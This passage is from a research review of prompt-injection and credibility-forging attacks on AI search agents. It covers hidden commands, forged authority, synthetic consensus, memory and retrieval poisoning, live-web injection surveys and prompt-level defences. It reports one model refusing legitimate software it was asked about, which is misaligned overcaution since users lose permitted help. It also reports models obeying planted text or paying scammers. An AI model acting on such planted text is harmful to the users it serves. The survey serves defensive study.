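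The closest study comes from hiring, where a model compares a single résumé with a job description. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, added four kinds of material to professional profiles: commands, invisible keywords, fabricated experience and manipulated job details. They put each kind in four positions, making 16 combinations, and some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Fabricated experience is a forged credential, but the study didn't compare the same fabrication hidden and in plain view, which the interaction formula requires. The model also had no second source that might contradict the résumé.

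Some real job applicants hide false credentials in their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) divides the hidden content of real résumés into commands and data, and the data includes lists of skills and invented experience. According to the study, hidden qualifications can raise an applicant's score in any kind of screening system, while a command works only if the system has a particular weakness. This is a plausible reason to combine hiding with forgery, but counting hidden credentials doesn't show how much either contributes to an attack's success.

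In this literature, a "compound attack" may combine techniques other than hidden content and forged credibility. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, both planted passages and tampered with the user's query. They report success rates 4 to 16 percentage points higher than with planted passages alone.

### Do several credibility signals add up?

SearchGEO does show what happens when an attacker combines credibility signals. The citation chain uses both authority and agreement between sources, so readers might compare its result with the sum of the results for forged authority and synthetic consensus. All figures in the table are percentages.

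| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Sum of the two | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 70.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 70.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
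| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 45.5 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 11.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
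| **Average** | **13.4** | **14.2** | **24.8** | **39.0** | **37.2** |

The signals appeared to strengthen each other on Grok 4.3 but not on Gemini 3 Flash. On Grok 4.3, the citation chain succeeded 29.5 percent of the time, nearly twice the sum for the separate signals, 15.9 percent. On Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 65.9 percent of the time, below the sum of 100 percent.

The sum is an unfair standard for Gemini 3 Flash because it comes to 100 percent, which no attack can exceed. A better standard treats the two signals as independent chances to fool the model, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.273) × (1 − 0.727), or about 80 percent. The chain also fell short of this standard and did worse than synthetic consensus alone. Across the thirteen models, the chain beat the sum on six, fell below it on five and equalled it on two.

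None of these differences strictly measures an interaction, because the chain isn't simply forged authority plus synthetic consensus. The consensus attack already includes a source that looks institutional, so adding the two rates counts some of the authority twice. The chain's cross-references also make the claim look better supported, but they can help a careful agent trace everything back to one page. The attacks also differ in their texts and number of planted results, and no condition tests the claim with neither forged authority nor synthetic consensus.

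Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as consensus before they will recommend an unfamiliar product, but that an explicit authority prompts Gemini 3 Flash to check. This explanation is a guess, and results from the other Gemini models give it little support. Gemini 3.5 Flash was much more vulnerable to the chain than to consensus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally vulnerable to both.

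*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* helps provide the missing baseline. The researchers presented the same invented brand and false claim about it at three levels: a bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post; a natural-looking guide or review that included the claim; and an official-looking page with ratings, certifications and reports. For each level, they added 770 planted pages to the same 72,039 real ones. Ten models answered 120 questions, and the researchers counted how often an agent recommended the brand after seeing it on a planted page.

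Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it 29.7 percent of the time at the first level, 38.6 percent at the second and 51.6 percent at the third. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 33.3, 47.6 and 46.8 percent. The average over all ten models rose from 43.4 to 48.0 to 51.0 percent. The rate rose at both steps for only three models, and two (Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3) were slightly less vulnerable at the third level than at the first.

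So the bare assertion accounted for most of the success rate, and the added credibility raised the average by about eight points. Even that increase is uncertain because the levels also differ in page type and wording. The rates aren't comparable with SearchGEO's because they exclude runs in which the agent never saw the brand and count weak praise, such as calling a product worth considering. Leaving out the "neither" condition would still be misleading, because a researcher who tested only the third level could credit all 51 percent to forged credibility.

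### Different sources, repeated sources and rank

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted sources, though only on Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded 39 percent of the time with one source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. The citation chain's success rate rose similarly. Repeating one forged institutional page two or three times made almost no difference.

Repeated pages also take up places in the results. If planted pages worked mainly by crowding out legitimate ones, the copies should have helped as well. They did not, so the model apparently responded to what looked like new sources.

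By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that a second, identical table swayed models almost as much when it came from the same user as when it came from another user. Their models had to choose between two values for a fictional fact, with no other evidence. A search agent has other results, can use prior knowledge to recommend a brand, and may recognise a page it has just read. This could explain the different findings, but so could the choice of model, because the SearchGEO test used only one model, which Schuster and colleagues didn't test.

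The position of the planted results had no statistically significant effect. Three consensus pages succeeded 77.3 percent of the time at the top of the ten results, 63.6 percent in the middle and 76.7 percent at the bottom (p = 0.27). For the citation chain, the rates were 69.0, 64.3 and 65.1 percent (p = 0.89). With so few questions, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Rank plausibly matters less for a model that receives all ten results than for a person who clicks on the first.

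Three consensus pages at the top succeeded 72.7 percent of the time in the main experiment and 77.3 percent in the rerun, so a difference of a few points between two attacks on one model could easily be noise.

### Robust models can fail elsewhere

Model choice mattered more than any other factor in SearchGEO, and the two safest models seemed to resist attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and probably relied on knowledge from its training.

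The more effective way to forge a page varies by model. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on fake recommendations in 24 percent of cases when a model-written review replaced the whole text of a page, and in 47 percent when the researchers kept a real page and changed only the brand's name. The other models in the study were more vulnerable to the fully invented article. An attacker would need control of the real page to change the name, so the threat is different from the one in SearchGEO. But a genuine review with one name changed contains few of the signs of coordination that the model had noticed in SearchGEO.

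GPT-5.4-mini did much worse when the recommendation was for agent skills, which are files of instructions for doing a new task. Chen and colleagues tested ten high-stakes scenarios for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with three planted sources that all recommended an invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill in all ten and gave the user the exact install command, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. On 18 matched scenarios across OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

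In four OpenClaw scenarios, hidden text also succeeded four times on GPT-5.4-mini and three times on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted it in all 88 cases in the main experiment. Perhaps a model can use prior knowledge to recommend an established password manager but has none about a new skill, so it has to rely on the search results. The researchers didn't test this explanation. Four scenarios are too few to say much about hidden text in general, but they do show that the low average success rates on product questions may not carry over to other tasks.

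Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score, but it also rejected legitimate software. With clean search results, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten scenarios and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the skill only read information, for example summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped making false rejections but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It made no false rejections in three clean tests on Hermes Agent or in eight on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. A test of combined attacks would need to include clean questions, because an ASR can't distinguish a model that spots a forgery from one that rejects everything.

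### Failed attacks can still change the answer

The ASR also misses answers that move towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. To measure this, a judge scored each answer from 0 (it matches the reference answer) to 1 (the attacker's claim has replaced it). The researchers then subtracted the score of the same model's answer to the clean version of the question:

Shift = score(attacked answer) − score(clean answer)

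A failed attack counts as a silent shift if this difference is at least 0.3. Among failed attacks, silent shifts made up 15.0 percent for citation chains, 9.6 percent for forged authority, 8.8 percent for synthetic consensus, and between 2.5 and 2.7 percent for the hidden-text and snippet attacks.

A few of these shifts are probably chance, because a model can give two different answers to the same question. The hidden-text attacks moved the average failed answer slightly away from the attacker's claim, so their shift rate of about 2.5 percent may be close to noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight silent shifts in 264 attacks (3.0 percent), barely above that level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 24 (9.1 percent). The citation chain's 15 percent is much too high to attribute to chance, so the ASR understates the attacker's influence for credibility attacks.

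Successful attacks usually made the answer look less credible. An outside judge that was not told about the attack gave these answers an average credibility score of 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for answers after failed attacks. Models scored their own answers higher than the judge did. On consumer IT questions, the models gave their own successfully attacked answers 0.61, while the judge gave the same answers 0.30.

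### Persuasion inside commands

An attacker can also make a command look credible. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed persuasive instructions on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They tested web agents, which click through a site to complete a task. They counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link, which is a different outcome from endorsing a claim in a written answer.

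The benchmark combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted texts. Each text uses one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or social proof (the suggestion that other people are doing something), and one of five techniques for manipulating language models. The attacks succeeded in 25 percent of runs overall: 13 percent on GPT-5, 17 percent on Llama 4 Maverick, 20 percent on Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27 percent on GPT-OSS-120B, 30 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43 percent on DeepSeek-R1. Llama's low rate offers little reassurance because the model completed only 22 percent of the ordinary tasks.

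Each principle appeared in 540 runs. Social proof succeeded in 31.9 percent of its runs, authority in 24.1 percent and appeals to a shared identity in 18.3 percent. As in SearchGEO, the appearance of agreement worked better than authority alone. A small change that tied the text to the user's task raised the average success rate from 3.3 to 18.6 percent on one calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 percent on one food delivery task.

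Korgul and colleagues did not test the bare command without persuasion, so nobody can calculate how much the persuasion added. They also placed the injected text where a person could read it, in fields such as event locations and profile descriptions. Their benchmark therefore varies the type of credibility signal but does not test the effect of hiding the text.

### Do models refuse commands but believe evidence?

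Chen and colleagues attribute their results to safety training. They argue that it teaches a model to recognise and refuse instructions in web content, but that attacks on credibility contain no instructions, so the model has nothing to refuse and reaches the attacker's intended conclusion on its own.

In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues found that injected commands had almost no effect. But when the planted pages introduced a made-up standard for comparing products, without any instruction, the attacker's product became the top choice in 16 to 28 percent of reports.

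The effect of a command's wording partly fits the theory. Graves found that telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions lowered compliance with invisible text from 32.0 to 23.9 percent on Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8 to 6.1 percent on GPT-5.2. In TRAP, override wording was also the least successful of the five techniques, at 14.6 percent against 30.7 percent for the best. Models may well have learned to resist the best-known form of attack. In Graves's test, however, override wording raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 43.7 to 59.6 percent.

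*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the most careful test. The researchers built 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains software or settles disputes between buyers and sellers. In one case, a buyer wants a larger refund than the order record allows. The researchers kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same, and changed only what the planted text is meant to make the agent believe. They tested GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The last column gives the results with DRIFT's isolator, a filter that removes suspected injections before the agent reads them.

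| What the planted text targets | Refund example | ASR, no defence | ASR, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should pay the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rules | Company policy adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
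| The meaning of a record | The listed amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | The authorised refund is the larger sum | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these together | A combination of reasons | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Without a defence, asking directly for the larger refund worked about as well as giving a false reason for it. Two kinds of false reason did slightly worse than the direct request, and three did better. This contradicts the simple version of the theory that models refuse commands and accept evidence. Combining several false reasons barely improved on the best single one (21.8 against 21.2 percent), which also suggests that the effects of combined deceptions don't simply add up.

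The filter column supports the narrower claim that commands are easier to detect. The filter stopped most attempts to change the goal but let through many false statements about the facts. The agents showed the same pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack on its goal, it called the text manipulative 69.2 percent of the time, and it did so least often for false statements about facts or records. However, Zhang and colleagues made resistance easier than it would be on the open web, because the user's request named the record or procedure that settled each question, whereas a shopper rarely tells an assistant which source to trust.

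Commands also succeed when they are planted as goals in an agent's memory of earlier work. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each used the planted goal in more than 40 percent of their answers, though none of them had followed a hidden command in SearchGEO. The goal worked much better when it was close to the user's request, and even GPT-5.5 then used it 54.0 percent of the time. Models may give more weight to their own memory than to a web page, or they may fail to identify a relevant goal as a command.

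Evidence and instructions can be hard to tell apart. Damianakis and Psounis count a statement of fact as an indirect instruction if it is worded to make the model do something. A page that calls a product the standard choice for every user could be evidence, an instruction or both.

A model may act on a claim even when it rates that claim as untrustworthy. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate the credibility of false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, and then to carry out a user's request based on each notice. Gemini 3.6 Flash still took the harmful action for 27 percent of the notices it had rated untrustworthy, and Qwen3-14B did so for 99 percent. Teaching models to recognize untrustworthy evidence would therefore solve only part of the problem.

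Training helped, which fits the idea that models have had too little training in handling false content. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, and both then took fewer harmful actions on real attacks outside their training data. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't first ask the models for a credibility rating.

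The best available evidence suggests that forged credibility can make commands more effective. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the same command succeeded far more often when the model represented it as the user's words. If models simply refused commands and believed evidence, forged credibility would add little to a hidden command and more to a hidden claim. The forged identity in the experiment was the user's, however, and a false institute may not make a command more effective. The result still suggests that a test of how hidden content and forged credibility interact should include both hidden commands and hidden claims, since the effect could differ between them.

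## How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

Most experiments start with the attacker's page already in the model's input, but a real attacker has to get the page retrieved first. SearchGEO, for example, put its planted results into every first search.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang and colleagues, describes how earlier experiments skipped the step of getting the malicious text retrieved. Some researchers put the text in a user's latest email and had the user ask about that email. Some built a document store around a single malicious text, and others needed the user's question to contain special trigger words.

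Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 standard collections, each holding between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether the retriever ranked it in the top five. A command alone never reached the top five. Copying the user's question into the text helped, but in one collection of arguments it worked only about 20 percent of the time. Text optimised for the retriever reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and usually more than 80 percent of the time in the hardest ones. The optimisation cost as little as $0.21 per question. Once retrieved, the command also worked on most of the 11 open models they tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families.

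The attack's success depended on how well the legitimate documents matched the question, while the number of documents made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured the match by the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document. In the largest collection, this score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A question that many good pages answer should therefore be harder to attack than an obscure one.

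The attacker in this experiment knew the question in advance and could query the embedding model. Text optimised for one embedding model often failed on another. Text built with a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10 percent of the time when the retriever used OpenAI's embeddings. A public search engine may also rank pages quite differently from the retrievers in these tests.

The failure of bare commands is weaker evidence about commands inside genuine pages. If someone hides a sentence in a popular recipe, a retriever that selects the recipe may also return the sentence. A false claim about a product is also more likely to be retrieved than a bare command, because it matches the topic of the user's question. Researchers have to examine real pages to find out how often such text might reach models.

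### Searching 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count so far. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (individual web servers). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and searched every page for them.

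The search produced 27,860 matches, more than half of which were false alarms. Tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked them, opening some pages in a browser, to decide whether the text instructed an AI system or only discussed such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

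The researchers describe these figures as a lower bound. Common Crawl has little content from behind logins, and a site can show an injection to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. A phrase search also misses text in images, most text in other languages and any wording not on the list.

To collect more examples, the researchers searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help describe what injections look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrases.

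A few people may be responsible for many of the injections. 54 templates cover 95 percent of them, and one template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Those hosts may share an operator or a piece of software. Another template, an instruction for the AI system to send its user to a particular website, appears 1,262 times, all on one host. Counting pages therefore makes the practice look more widespread than counting hosts does.

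Site operators themselves wrote 80.6 percent of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6 percent came from people who supplied content, such as job advertisements, to a platform, and only 1.8 percent came from users posting comments.

Injection rates were low among the 10,000 most visited domains and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million, although job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among highly ranked domains. Since search engines tend to favour well-known sites, users may encounter injections less often than the number of affected pages suggests.

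Many injections had also been there for a long time. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection in that copy. Others disappeared quickly, and 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements had gone by January 2026, for example because a job listing had closed.

### Most of the text never appears on screen

About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of the response that a browser never displays. These included 7,887 in headers (information the server sends along with the page), 1,996 in structured data written for search engines, 675 in comments and 221 in other metadata. Site owners had used styling to hide another 2,703 in ordinary page elements. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible to a visitor.

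These figures show that people write injections for machines, but not that the injections reach them. Half of the injections were in headers, and an extractor that keeps only a page's text discards the headers, so these injections would probably never reach the model in a typical RAG system. They are more likely to affect a scraper or a coding agent that reads the whole server response.

### Attacks, protests and jokes

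Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. An injection could have more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of all injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
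| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract private data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The host counts suggest that much of the disruption is self-defence, although the researchers class it as offensive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive injections and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. In one published example, the site owner tells the AI system to return random numbers and adds that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The owner apparently wants to make scraping the site unpleasant, not to deceive people who ask a chatbot questions.

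Injections meant to identify bots are also mostly defensive. Typically, an employer uses a job advertisement to instruct any AI system reading it to include a certain phrase in the application, so that the employer can recognise applications written by bots. Less often, a site owner instructs the agent to visit a special address, and the visit reveals the agent to the owner.

Reputation manipulation is the purpose closest to the product recommendations in SearchGEO. It includes 1,040 injections that promote content or products, 542 that demand a citation, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that promote a job candidate. The total may be too low, because the researchers seem to have put most of the 1,262 commands to visit a particular website under "no clear purpose", although the owner of that site presumably wanted visitors.

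Nearly all the injections (99 percent) order the model to abandon its task, and 43 percent also try to remove its restrictions. The researchers conclude that people rely on direct orders much more than on persuasion. They reached this result partly because they searched for phrases that give orders, so they could not have found a page that hides false praise but contains no command. Hidden claims of that kind misled several products in Li's tests, while current models mostly resist hidden commands.

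### Do models obey what is already on the web?

The same researchers tested 100 of these commands on 13 models in four page formats, as described earlier. They chose distinct commands instead of sampling in proportion to how often each occurs, so the results cover a wide range of wording but don't estimate what share of all injections would work.

Models followed the command in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) did so in 4.2 percent of runs, medium ones in 0.6 percent and large ones in 1.2 percent. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the command in five of 800 runs (0.6 percent). Models followed the command most often in plain text, where the rate was 8.0 percent for small models and between 2.4 and 3.4 percent for the other groups.

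Even the plain-text figures may be too low for commands that reach a model. Removing the markup also removes comments and headers, so any of the 100 commands in them would have been missing from the plain-text version.

The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1 percent of their runs, compared with 4.8 percent for small models. But in six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

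The task was to summarise a page. A manipulated agent with access to email or money could do more harm than a manipulated summary, but it may also have safeguards that a model on its own lacks. The study doesn't measure that harm or the effect of those safeguards.

### What security companies have found

Four security teams also published findings from the live web in 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, appeared in March. In April, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described pages that the security company Forcepoint had found using a few trigger phrases. Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* in July.

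| Source | Sample | What it could not see | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl snapshots of 2–3 billion pages each | Most social media, sites behind logins, uncommon wording | None given |
| Sewani | Ten selected pages | How common such pages are, and pages without the trigger phrases | None given |
| Unit 42 | Pages in the company's own monitoring data, with no total given; twelve numbered cases and one scam advert | How common such pages are on the web as a whole | No confirmed success against a working ad checker |
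| Zscaler | Two campaigns | How common such campaigns are | Tests of the live pages on 26 models |

Google's researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One page had text meant to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. The malicious examples were crude, and the researchers thought most came from individual site authors who were experimenting or joking. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

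Google did find 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is the only measurement of change over time in the four reports, but Google gives no absolute numbers. A rise from 25 to 33 pages would produce the same percentage as one from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also used the same public archive as Khodayari and colleagues, so both studies miss whatever the archive leaves out.

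Sewani treats all ten pages as attacks, but several do not look like attacks. One hides a copyright notice that tells the AI system to refuse questions and write a poem about corn. Another asks the AI to credit the author, then to repeat the word "cows". A third tells AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle. Sewani also suggests that shared templates are a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but say their data do not show coordination, and people can easily copy a joke from one another.

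Unit 42's figures come from a different source and look different. The most common intent was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 percent). Without the number of pages, readers can't tell whether 14.2 percent means a handful of cases or thousands. Unit 42 also rates severity by the action requested, not by what happened, so a single hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system has acted on it.

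The two counts also differ on visibility. Unit 42 classified 37.8 percent of delivery methods as visible plain text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 1.5 percent of the injections they found as visible. Unit 42's list of methods doesn't include headers, but excluding them from Khodayari and colleagues' larger survey raises its visible share only to about 3 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team selected its pages. The share of live injections that visitors can see will remain uncertain until someone applies one method to both samples.

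Adding the companies' cases together would count some of them twice. A site with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal is on both Sewani's list and Unit 42's. Another site, designed to make agents buy running shoes, is among Unit 42's cases and on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the payment scam it reported.

Unit 42's own web article shows how hard the sorting can be. It opens with an instruction meant to protect AI agents, which tells them to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them.

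### A scam that some models paid for

The payment scam that Zscaler reported is better evidence of danger, because the company tested the page on agents that could spend money. The scammers wrote documentation for a fake Python library and filled the page with search terms so that people and agents looking for the library would find it. They used structured data and off-screen text to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The scammers also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

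Zscaler gave 26 models tools for browsing and payment, with no spending limit and no real money. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO.

This test provides little evidence about hidden text in particular, because the page also displayed the payment options to human visitors and Zscaler did not test a version without the hidden part. An agent might have paid because the fee looked like a normal step in getting the library to work. The test also had no spending limit, which made it easier for the scammer than a careful real deployment would be.

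It is unclear whether the scam has ever worked on a real agent. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

### Reviewers, buttons and a court filing

Some people target AI systems that are given a particular document directly, so the hidden text doesn't have to be retrieved. In July 2025, journalists reported that scientists had hidden instructions in preprints, papers posted online before publication, to get favourable reviews from AI systems. The instructions could reach an assistant when a reviewer gave it the paper. The reports show that scientists tried to influence reviews, but not that any reviewer's assistant obeyed. Unit 42 lists this among the earlier cases that had little known impact.

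Hidden commands seem to be rare in successful papers, since Murray's tool found none in those accepted at a machine learning conference. But most preprints never appear at such a conference.

Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that a US court filing also contained white text on a white background. Website owners used the same method 25 years ago to influence search engines. People may also give court filings directly to an AI system.

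A Microsoft report from February 2026 describes attacks that deliver instructions to AI assistants through links instead of retrieved pages. Some websites have buttons that invite visitors to ask an AI assistant about the page. CyberExperts' *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) explains that the link behind such a button can contain an instruction that changes what the assistant remembers. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts in 60 days and suggests that security teams look for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

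These links try to plant a credibility signal in the assistant's memory, where it could affect later answers about other pages, so they are relevant to forged authority even though the instruction doesn't come from a retrieved document. CyberExperts warns that defences for retrieved text do not detect them, and that staff who ask an assistant for a neutral comparison of suppliers may be the most affected. The count covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how many people clicked the buttons or whether any assistant later changed its advice.

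### Forged authority on live pages

Several live pages combine hidden content with false claims of authority. Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to influence an AI system that checks adverts. The hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advert, while the visible page showed people a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a working ad checker.

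Other sites present themselves as authoritative. Khodayari and colleagues found a template with text that calls the page the authoritative source on its topic and instructs the model to trust no other. It appeared on 540 pages, all on one host. Unit 42 also describes a site impersonating a betting company, which recommends itself as the only official site in footer text that is visible but that few people would read.

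The best-documented case is a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. The scammers used its name at a different web address and added structured data that falsely named the real company's site as the publisher. In hidden text near the bottom of the page, they called the fake site the verified destination for DeBank, invented signs of trust to support the claim, and instructed AI systems to rank the site first. This is close to the combination of hidden content and forged authority that no laboratory experiment has properly tested.

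Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank. The result depended on what else the models could see:

- With the official site among the sources, no model accepted the fake one.
- With other web sources but without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With the fake site alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

The fake page was therefore least effective when the models could compare it with the real one. This is encouraging for search agents, because a search for a well-known company will usually return its official site, but an unfamiliar product may have no official page for comparison. Zscaler also asked the models directly which addresses to trust, and this probably made them more careful than an ordinary question about cryptocurrency would.

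The test can't show whether hiding and forgery strengthened each other. The fake page contained a hidden command, hidden claims of authority and false structured data, and Zscaler did not test the page with any of them removed. One model failed in each of two settings, so chance could also explain which models failed.

None of these web surveys looked for synthetic consensus. A phrase search can find a page with text instructing an AI system to trust it, but not five ordinary-looking reviews from one seller that all praise the same product. To find those, investigators would have to link the pages to one owner and show that their shared claim is false, which is much harder across billions of pages. The published counts would therefore be the same whether the attack that worked best in SearchGEO, a false authority supported by pages that cite it, was common or almost unknown on the live web.

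## Can the prompt or the model be made to resist?

The operator of a search agent can add a warning to the prompt, mark web text as untrusted, choose a model with better training, or screen each passage before the model reads it. Cleaning removes only hidden text, but these defences can also act on visible text. Developers designed them mainly to stop models from obeying planted commands. In two recent tests that also included false evidence, the defences usually gave much less protection against it.

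### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defence to add is a paragraph in the system prompt warning the model that web pages may be hostile. The model reads this warning before any search results arrive, and the operator hopes the model will then treat the results more carefully.

Chen and colleagues tested an unusually thorough warning, based on the OWASP entries for prompt injection and misinformation. It ranks evidence in five tiers and requires two or three independent sources before the agent accepts a claim. It also tells the agent to check whether a site's domain is authentic, treat all web content as potentially hostile, and flag signs of injection.

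They tested three of the more vulnerable models against the same 264 attacks in each of three setups: the plain agent from their main experiment, the same agent with the warning, and the OpenClaw assistant with its standard workspace. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | Setup | Hidden commands | Hidden evidence | Snippet mismatch | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | All six |
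|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain agent | 2.3 | 18.2 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Warning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 54.5 | 68.2 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | OpenClaw | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 79.5 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Plain agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Warning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 13.6 | 45.5 | 12.9 |
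| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenClaw | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 11.4 | 22.7 | 40.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Plain agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 17.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Warning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 25.0 | 6.1 |
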